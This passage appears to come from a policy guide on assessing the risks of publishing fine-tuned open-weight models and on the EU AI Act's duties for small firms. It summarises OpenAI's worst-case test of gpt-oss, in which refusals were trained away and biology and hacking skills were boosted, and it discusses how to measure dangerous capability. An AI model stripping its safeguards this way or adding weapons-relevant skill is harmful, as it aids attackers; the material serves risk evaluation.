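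The measure is crude, because a model can answer textbook biology questions without being able to help in a laboratory, and it may be less accurate on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. Two old model families also can't establish a general rule. A small model released in 2026 may contain more knowledge than a small Llama 3 model did, so a fine-tuner shouldn't treat a low parameter count as proof of safety.

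### Whether the base model's maker has done the work

A fine-tuner would save a lot of effort if the maker of the base model had already tested it without safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues looked for signs of such testing in what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their models and found none.

A larger review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND, reached a similar result. They argue that developers mostly use evaluations that were designed for closed models and don't account for the distinct risks of open weights. They proposed a set of "proportional evaluation" practices and checked 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, against them. Only one family fulfilled all four practices that the review counted, and most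 fulfilled none. A small publisher should therefore look for a worst-case test in the base model's documentation, but shouldn't expect to find one.

In the worst-case test that Tse and colleagues describe, the developer tampers with its own model as an attacker would, measures the dangerous abilities that result, and compares them with what people can already get elsewhere. They would base the amount of testing on that comparison. A model that exceeds the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

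Some of the authors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so benefits from light rules for most releases. But the principle resembles the balancing step that Mougan and colleagues propose, and it exempts thousands of hobbyists from a test that none of them could afford.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss. The researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging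 its general ability. They then trained it further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises.

They tested whether the altered model reached the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. They also assessed how much the model added to what was already available, by comparing it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests.

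The table gives the results of OpenAI's four biology tests for gpt-oss after the malicious training.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that textbooks leave out | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
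| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", so a model that was mostly weaker than o3 was probably below that level too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on these tests and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, it remained weaker than o3.

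Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. In the model card, OpenAI argued that on most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously trained gpt-oss without such training.

Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and made the added risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was. The comparison with o3 makes that risk look too small. An attacker who uses o3 has to get around OpenAI's monitoring and may lose the account, whereas nobody can take away a downloaded model. An open model that only equals o3 can therefore still give an attacker something new.

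METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" in advance but didn't share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came.

Even this expensive study doesn't cover every small developer who builds on gpt-oss. METR notes that the study excluded the case of a biology startup that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights for others to develop further. An attacker could start from the startup's improved version instead of OpenAI's. The startup would therefore need its own assessment, with a far smaller budget than OpenAI's.

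### A release sequence for small publishers

Suppose three people at a biology startup have fine-tuned an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 laboratory protocols, step-by-step instructions for experiments. The model finds mistakes in a protocol before a scientist wastes a week following it. The three want to publish the weights so university laboratories can use them for free. They can't simulate an attacker with a million dollars to spend, but they can work out how much risk their fine-tuning has added.

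**Does the fine-tune add dangerous knowledge or skill, or only style?** The hobbyist's role-play stories teach a model to write in character and almost certainly teach it nothing about pathogens. An attacker seeking help with a weapon would gain nothing by removing the safeguards from this model instead of from its base. For severe risks such as weapons, the hobbyist can end the assessment here, after perhaps an hour looking through the training data.

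However, style can itself be harmful. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A capability test would not catch a role-play model that writes such material, so the hobbyist has to search the stories for it and remove it before training.

Training data can also contain private information. The Erlangen team trained its model on letters with patients' names left in, and anyone with the weights could search for memorised details for as long as they liked. The team should keep that model inside the hospital, even if its medical capabilities are harmless.

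The startup's model does add a skill, and the same skill could help someone who keeps failing to grow a dangerous organism. The startup should also find out whether the base model's developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences available for open weights, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. But a fine-tuner can add that knowledge, perhaps without realising it had been filtered out.

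**Is the fine-tuned model stronger than its base on a relevant test?** The startup can run both models on the WMDP biology questions in minutes on a rented GPU. Models rarely refuse these questions, so the startup doesn't have to create an unsafe version to get a useful score. If the base model gets 62% right and the fine-tuned one gets 62.5%, the difference could easily be chance.

The startup shouldn't stop at this result, because it trained the model to find mistakes and not to answer quiz questions. In the gpt-oss study, too, the model was very capable on written questions but fell far short of human experts at debugging protocols. The startup therefore plants one mistake in each of 200 harmless protocols that it kept out of the training data. The results are:

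| | Fine-tuned model finds it | Fine-tuned model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model finds it** | 48 | 12 |
| **Base model misses it** | 42 | 98 |

The base model finds 60 mistakes (30%) and the fine-tuned model finds 90 (45%). As with the clinic's refusals, only the protocols on which the models differ count in the comparison. The fine-tuned model does better on 42 of these and the base model on 12, a split that is very unlikely to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 8 to 22 percentage points. The fine-tuning has clearly made the model better at a skill with dangerous uses.

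If the model had shown no gain on either test, the startup could reasonably have published it. An attacker might still find the fine-tuned version easier to train further, but would have little reason to prefer it to the base. The criterion in EU law is instead how much computing power the modification used, which is a poor indicator of which skills it added.

**Is an equally capable model already public?** The startup next runs the 200 protocols through other open-weight models. Suppose the best one of similar size finds 38% of the mistakes, and one that needs a server full of GPUs finds 60%. Anyone with such a server can already get more help than the startup's model would give, but someone with an ordinary gaming computer can't. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because these models take so much computing power and expertise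 to run. Renting access to the large model isn't equivalent to running it privately, because the company that hosts it can keep logs. A fair comparison therefore uses models that the same people could run in private, and by that standard the startup's model is more capable than what is already public.

**Developers who are in doubt should stage the release or find outside testers.** Z.AI staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model because of concerns about misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested it first, then more people got access through an API, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a general tiered system in which a model's degree of openness depends on its demonstrated safety and on the risk in context.

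The startup could stage its release on a small scale by first running the model on its own server for ten university laboratories. It could see their queries and switch the model off. It should decide beforehand which findings would stop publication, because otherwise the staged release would only delay publication. Letting approved users download the weights is riskier, since one leaked copy has the same effect as full publication.

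Outside testers can provide expertise the startup lacks. A biosecurity specialist could tell in a day whether the mistakes the model finds would delay an attacker. An organisation like SecureBio may not have time for a three-person firm, but a university biosafety officer may be easier to reach.

The startup could also remove every protocol that involves dangerous organisms or techniques for making them more harmful, then retrain the model and repeat the test. If most of its users study yeast and plants, they would lose very little. Some risk would remain, because the model's general skill at debugging may carry over to the removed subjects. The test should therefore include some harmless protocols that use similar techniques.

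The whole sequence might take the startup a week, mostly spent preparing and checking the 200 protocols. The startup would have to repeat the test after any significant change, which Tse and colleagues say includes new training data, new training methods, added tools and a different form of release. So even if the model was acceptable on the startup's own server, the startup would need to reassess it before putting the weights online.

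### When "already available" is a good argument

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that openness should be judged by "marginal risk", the extent to which a release raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives. The reasoning is incomplete but sound. If the same people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives honest users of it.

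However, Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the results of this comparison can mislead because they require shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. The startup got opposite answers from two public models, and a less careful publisher could have picked the convenient one.

A series of small additions can also become a large one, as Tse and colleagues warn. Suppose each new release is 5% more capable, on some measure of dangerous skill, than the best model already public. Every publisher can truthfully say that the release changes little. After $n$ releases, capability has grown by a factor of

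$$(1 + 0.05)^n$$

which passes 2 at the fifteenth release. Fifteen publishers have then doubled what an attacker can download, and none of them has failed the test.

The comparison point has risen quickly. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss in 2025 and judged that even the best models were well below expert hackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. A publisher who now compares a hacking model with GLM 5.3 could approve its release because it adds nothing to what open models can already do, even though it might have abilities that no open model had a year earlier.

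Closed models are an even more generous comparison, because open models take time to catch up with them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. For cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. An open release that catches up sooner shortens that time, even if a closed model could already do everything it does.

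None of this counts much against the hobbyist. Role-play models that add no knowledge to their base models don't raise the comparison point, however many are published. It rises only when somebody publishes a model that beats every comparable one, as the startup's would. A publisher in that position needs an absolute limit as well as a relative one, and OpenAI used both for gpt-oss. The startup could decide, before testing, not to publish any version that matches trained biologists at finding mistakes in protocols. That limit wouldn't change when other people released stronger models.

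The startup could also wait a few months for another developer to release an equally capable model to the public. The delay would do a small firm little harm, but the startup's decision would then depend on the other developer's, and the review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that the other developer may have done very little testing.

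## The EU AI Act's lighter duties for small firms

The biology startup could choose how carefully to assess its model before publishing it, but a firm that sells AI for certain sensitive uses in the EU will soon have less choice. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, most duties depend on what a system is for. A small firm with a high-risk product gets some relief but is not exempt.

Suppose a 12-person company in Belgium sells software that ranks job applicants. A recruiter uploads a job description and CVs, and an open-weight model that the company has fine-tuned scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Most customers interview only applicants who score 70 or more. The company has 200 customers and an annual turnover of €1.5 million. Under the Act, the company is the provider because it sells the system under its own name, and its customers are deployers.

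### Why ranking applicants counts as high-risk

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, such as scoring people's credit and selecting job applicants. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics.

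The European Commission published draft guidelines on these rules in May 2026. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, a tool that filters and ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input for the decision. This applies even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because the draft treats a specific recommendation as decisive. A tool that finds discriminatory wording in job adverts is not high-risk.

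### What the company has to do

The table summarises Articles 9 to 17 as they appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked.

| Article | The company's duty | Lighter for a small firm? |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | Find, estimate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system before selling it | No |
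| 10: Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | No |
| 11: Technical documentation | Show in writing how the system meets the requirements | Yes, through a simplified form |
| 12: Logs | Make the software record events automatically | No |
| 13: Instructions | Tell customers how accurate the system is and when it may fail | No |
| 14: Human oversight | Make sure a recruiter can understand, overrule and stop the system | No |
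| 15: Accuracy and security | Keep the system accurate, robust and hard to tamper with | No |
| 16: General duties | Declare that the system conforms, register it and correct faults | No |
| 17: Quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents, and name who is responsible | Yes, scaled to size |

Article 9 matters most for the applicants. The company has to repeat its risk assessment throughout the system's life, using what it learns after launch. It must consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone who scores below 70 without opening their CVs. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, which is relevant if customers use it to choose apprentices.

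The company has to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", much as the clinic's developers set their limits before testing. But the Act gives no numbers for these, so the company chooses the metrics and thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

That choice can determine the result. Suppose the company runs 500 CVs through the software twice, changing only the applicant's name from a common Flemish one to a common Moroccan one. Of these, 80 score at least 70 under both names, 38 only under the Flemish name, and 17 only under the Moroccan name. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, by the method used for the clinic's refusals, so the software is treating otherwise identical CVs differently.

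Yet 97 CVs reach a score of 70 under Moroccan names, compared with 118 under Flemish names, a ratio of 82%. This is above the 80% rule of thumb that Asenion used in Singapore's pilot. If the company had chosen that rule as its only threshold, it could record a pass.

No outside body has to check this choice before the product goes on sale. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the Council of the EU's final text (2026). The company assesses its own product, and an authority may ask for the file later.

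### Size classes and the relief that comes with them

The Act uses the EU's general definitions of company size. The limits for the first three classes come from artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The limits for small mid-caps come from ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology firms. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that ACT got more than half of its funding from Apple.

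| Size class | Staff | Annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Under 10 | Up to €2 million |
| Small | Under 50 | Up to €10 million |
| Medium | Under 250 | Up to €50 million |
| Small mid-cap | Under 750 | Up to €150 million |

The first three classes together make up the SMEs. A firm that exceeds the turnover limit can still qualify if its balance sheet is within a separate limit. The company has 12 staff, so it is small rather than micro, even though its turnover is low enough for the micro class.

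**Documentation.** Providers of high-risk systems must document, among other things, how each system works, how they built and tested it, and how they manage its risks. SMEs and small mid-caps may provide this information in a simplified way, but only on a form that the Commission must create. The European Commission's *Article 11* page, based on the law as of 27 July 2026, still says the Commission "shall establish" the form, and it doesn't link to a finished version. Article 11 sets no deadline for the form. Until it exists, these firms can't use the simplified route and should prepare the full documentation.

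Article 17 lets a provider adapt its quality management procedures to the size of its organisation, as long as they are rigorous enough to ensure that its AI system complies with the Act. In a firm of 12 people, the same person might handle complaints and incident reports, and a shared folder might replace a document management system. Article 63 also lets SMEs comply with certain elements of the quality management requirements in a simplified way, but the Commission must first write guidelines on which elements qualify.

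Article 63 excludes firms with "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Broadly, a partner is another business that owns at least 25% of the firm, with exceptions for some investors such as venture capital funds. If a large recruitment agency bought 30% of the company, the company would lose this simplification even if its headcount and revenue stayed the same.

The European Commission's *Article 62* page lists training, advice channels and lower conformity assessment fees for SMEs. The lower fees don't help this company, because it assesses its own product. It could be much more useful for an authority to tell the company directly which bias tests it expects.

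**Sandboxes.** In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, for a limited time and according to an agreed plan. SMEs that meet the entry conditions get free, priority access. A firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't face fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. The main benefit for the ranking company would be an outside review of its thresholds before customers use the software.

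EU countries have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, four months before the company's duties begin. The Commission's AI Office may also open one for the whole EU, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. ACT expects this EU-wide sandbox to help small firms in regulated fields. But it will cover only systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A firm that builds on another company's model will usually have to use a national sandbox.

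A large company that breaks the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the limit is the lower of the two, so the ranking company could be fined at most €45,000. An authority can also order it to withdraw the product, which would be a much bigger threat than the fine to a firm that sells only one product.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

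Most of the recent changes come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The final text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Subject | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
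| Simplified documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management under Article 63 | Microenterprises | SMEs without partner or linked enterprises |
| Lower limit on fines | SMEs | Also small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices |
| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The only new relief for the ranking company is the change to Article 63 and the extra time. It already qualified for the simplified form and the lower limit on fines.

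The lawmakers extended relief to small mid-caps because firms that outgrow the SME class would otherwise suddenly face the rules for large companies. When the European Commission proposed the change, it estimated that this would help another 8,250 companies. The final text leaves small mid-caps out of Articles 62 and 63, although Mayer Brown's summary gives the impression that they now get all the SME exemptions. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also includes small mid-caps in its entry on simplified quality management, but the final Article 63 does not cover them.

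Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their authorities. These delays had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Without standards, a small firm has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data or an "appropriate" level of accuracy means. While the duties are postponed, anti-discrimination and data protection laws still apply to hiring.

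The Omnibus also lets more firms use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already do this under strict conditions, and now their customers and the makers of other systems can too. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The name-swapping test needs no real ethnicity data, so the company should start with that test.

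The postponement gives the company another way to avoid the high-risk duties. If it puts the software on the market before 2 December 2027, they apply only once it significantly changes the design. A firm could therefore avoid them for years by never improving its product, but might have to comply in full if it replaced an outdated model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

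This exception probably won't help the ranking company for long, because its base model will become outdated and customers will ask for new features. The exception could also cause harm if the company delayed fixing a biased model to avoid triggering the rules.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A deployer has lighter duties than a provider. An employer that uses the ranking software has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. But under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties in three situations, regardless of its size:

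- **It puts its own name on a high-risk system.** A recruitment agency that sells the software as "AgencyMatch" becomes the provider, even if its contract gives the duties to the original company.
- **It substantially modifies a high-risk system.** This means a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. An agency that retrains the model on its own past hires would probably qualify. A recruiter who moves a slider that the company built and tested would not.
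- **It gives another system a high-risk purpose.** An employer could do this by turning an ordinary office chatbot into a tool that ranks applicants.

The last case is the easiest to miss, because a new system prompt may be enough to trigger it. Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot counts as high-risk from the start if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. If the maker has excluded hiring, an employer who adapts the chatbot for hiring may become the provider.

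The first provider normally has to help the new one. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes sharing technical documentation and known failures and giving access for testing, and it makes refusal punishable by a fine. But a first provider that has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one does not have to help. A small employer that ignores the prohibition could therefore have all of a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them.

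The ranking company has a similar problem with the supplier of its model. The two need a written agreement specifying the information and technical help the company will get. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this rule, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company of 12 people seems unlikely to negotiate such an agreement with a multinational whose model it downloaded from Hugging Face. The separate duties for general-purpose models could also affect a fine-tuner, but only after very extensive training.

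### What compliance might cost

The best-known cost estimates come from a 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. For an AI system costing about €170,000, they estimated the work each duty would involve and converted it into labour costs.

| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
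| Documentation and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| **Total** | **€29,277** |

Even if the simplified form removed all the documentation work, it would cut the company's total cost by only 15%. Most of the money goes on oversight, accuracy and robustness, where small firms get no relief.

Renda and colleagues estimated separately that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. Setup alone would cost the ranking company 13% to 22% of a year's turnover. A firm of 12 may need a much simpler system than the one they had in mind. But if these figures are even roughly right, the guidelines under Article 63 could save the company far more than the documentation form could.

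The Commission's own proposal, also from 2021, gave much lower figures. It put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for the same €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

Critics thought the true cost would be much higher. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, calculated in 2021 that an SME with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. The €400,000 is about the highest setup cost for quality management plus one year of maintenance. He put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years.

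Three CEPS researchers, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, replied that the €31 billion figure treated all AI as high-risk, while the study had estimated that the rules would cover roughly 5% to 15% of it. They added that the highest cost estimates per system applied only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work. A careful developer would test its software for accuracy even without a law, so only the extra work should count as a cost of the rules.

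ACT now writes that compliance for a single high-risk product costs "hundreds of thousands of euros", and attributes this to Commission impact assessments without naming an author or method. That is similar to the estimate for the cost of a new quality management system, which a firm can use for all its products. All these figures are forecasts made before the law was final, and nobody can measure the real cost until firms have to comply.

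### Too little relief or too much

ACT welcomed the Omnibus but argues that a later deadline doesn't make compliance cheaper. It had asked for practical tools and templates but got mostly changes to the legal text. It also points out that nobody yet knows what small firms must do to enter the EU sandbox or what they will gain from it. Its complaint about a shortage of outside assessors doesn't concern the ranking company, but its complaint about tools does, because two of the main simplifications depend on a form and guidelines that the Commission has to write. A firm that can't afford a lawyer needs these well before the deadline.

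The opposing argument is that harm to applicants doesn't shrink with the seller's size. If each of the company's 200 customers receives 500 applications a year, the software scores 100,000. If 1% of those applicants miss out on an interview because of bias, 1,000 people are harmed each year. A corporation with 10,000 employees that built a similar tool only for its own hiring might affect far fewer.

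Small firms also use the kind of models in which researchers have found such bias. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three open models that match CVs to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and names associated with women in only 11%.

The Act largely follows this argument. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must weigh how many people the system could affect, how easily they can opt out and how much power the deployer has over them. The provider's size is not among the criteria. Most of the relief for small firms concerns how they document and organise their work, and Article 9 applies to them in full.

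Two other features favour small firms at the applicants' expense. The postponement lasts 16 months, during which the company's software would process about 133,000 applications without these safeguards. The limit on fines is also low compared with the cost of compliance. If a quality management system really cost €193,000, that would be more than four times the largest fine the company could face for not having one. Most of the incentive to comply would then have to come from the threat of losing its only product or its customers.

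The company can start the most important work without waiting for the Commission. It could run the name-swapping test in about two days, for a few dollars of computing, and repeat it for gender, age and disability. If it finds the bias in the example above, it can repair the model, remove names from its input, or stop offering a single score that encourages recruiters to reject people without reading their applications. It would then need to repeat the test, because hiding names leaves other clues, such as a school or a language.

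## The EU's one-third compute rule for fine-tuners

The company that ranks job applicants is the provider of its software, whichever model the software runs on. The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many products. The company fine-tuned such a model, and if that made it the provider of a new model, it would have these duties too.

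The Act says that fine-tuning can produce a new model but doesn't specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold for this based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

### The rule and its fallback values

Under the guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

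Some fine-tuners don't know the original figure and have no way to estimate it. They use a fallback value instead:

| Base model | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model without systemic risk | A third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Exceptions include models that can only transcribe speech. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore poses systemic risk, such as harm to public health or security that could spread through the many products built on it.

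The fallback is usually stricter than the real threshold, because most general-purpose models took more than the minimum of $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. A fine-tuner should therefore try to estimate the original model's training compute first. The Commission accepts any method the fine-tuner believes is accurate within 30%.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, treats significant change as the test and the one-third figure as an indication of it. In principle, a small fine-tune with an unusually large effect might therefore count as a new model. The European Commission is more reassuring in its FAQ, writing that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute threshold.

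The Commission doesn't appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. In late August, its website still had the July 2025 text. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026 but gives the same $10^{23}$ threshold, so the date is probably a mistake. The guidelines could still change, because the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Changing the $10^{25}$ threshold would also change the fallback value for models with systemic risk.

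### The arithmetic for an 8-billion-parameter model

The Commission suggests a common approximation for the training compute $C$ of a large language model:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

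Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the one-third threshold for modifying it is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, which is 50,000 times less than the threshold.

Since $P$ is the same before and after fine-tuning, it cancels out. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore exceeds the threshold when the new training data is more than a third as large as the original data, which for this model means more than 5 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed compute limit would allow less data for the large model.

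Fine-tuners who don't know their token count can estimate their compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example assumes that an A100 has a top speed of 300 trillion operations a second and achieves half of it. The costs below use that assumption and Runpod's price of $2.09 an hour. The token counts for the clinic and the biology startup are rough guesses.

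| Fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP | Share of threshold | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's 6,000 letters, three times over | 7 million | $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.0001% | $1 |
| The biology startup's 20,000 protocols | 40 million | $1.9 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.0008% | $7 |
| A larger specialist dataset | 100 million | $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.002% | $19 |
| A very large dataset | 100 billion | $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ | 2% | $19,000 |
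| Enough to reach the threshold | 5 trillion | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 100% | $930,000 |

LoRA takes somewhat less compute than these figures, because the software doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen weights. Storing the weights at lower precision, as the Erlangen team did, doesn't change the count. Even if the team's two graphics cards had each performed 300 trillion operations a second for all 58 hours, their total would have been nearly 2,000 times smaller than the threshold.

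The threshold is lower for base models that took less compute to train. Even for a base model trained with just over $10^{23}$ FLOP, reaching the threshold would cost about $130,000, so a small firm is very unlikely to do so by accident.

### When reinforcement learning could cross the line

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model produces its own training text, so a firm doesn't need to collect trillions of tokens and can continue a run for as long as it can pay.

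Suppose a startup has the 8-billion-parameter model generate 10 million answers to programming problems, each 10,000 tokens long. Training on these 100 billion tokens takes $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Generating them takes another $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is less than 3% of the threshold. To cross it, the startup would need about 375 million such answers.

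The result also depends on what counts as training compute. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it's unclear whether this includes generating the answers used for training. For a model with systemic risk, the count includes generating synthetic data that isn't public, even if the developer discards most of it. If a firm generated ten answers for every one it trained on, counting their generation would more than quadruple the total, from 6 to 26 operations per parameter for each training token. Developers don't have to count compute used to evaluate the model or to train a separate model that scores its answers.

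The firms most likely to exceed the one-third threshold are well-funded AI companies that spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars improving an open-weight model. They should keep records of all their compute, including the compute used to generate answers. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but expects the number could grow as firms use more compute to modify models.

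### What a fine-tuner above the threshold has to do

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give separate documentation to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A fine-tuner who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. The documentation must cover testing and its results, but the Act doesn't require providers of ordinary general-purpose models to carry out a safety evaluation.

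The duties are much heavier if the base model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The fine-tuner must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including with simulated attacks. Even at the fallback value, crossing this threshold would cost about $13 million in computing at the A100 price above, so few small firms will have these duties.

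**Open-source models.** Providers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint an EU representative. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and share the model for free. A licence that allows only research, or that requires extra permission above a certain number of users, doesn't qualify. The provider can sell optional support and prohibit certain dangerous uses, but it can't make the model available only on a website that charges users or shows them paid adverts. A fine-tuner should check the base model's licence first, because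 its restrictions may carry over to the modified version.

The hobbyist with the role-play model is even less likely to be affected, because the Act's definition of putting a model on the market covers free models only when they are supplied as part of a commercial activity.

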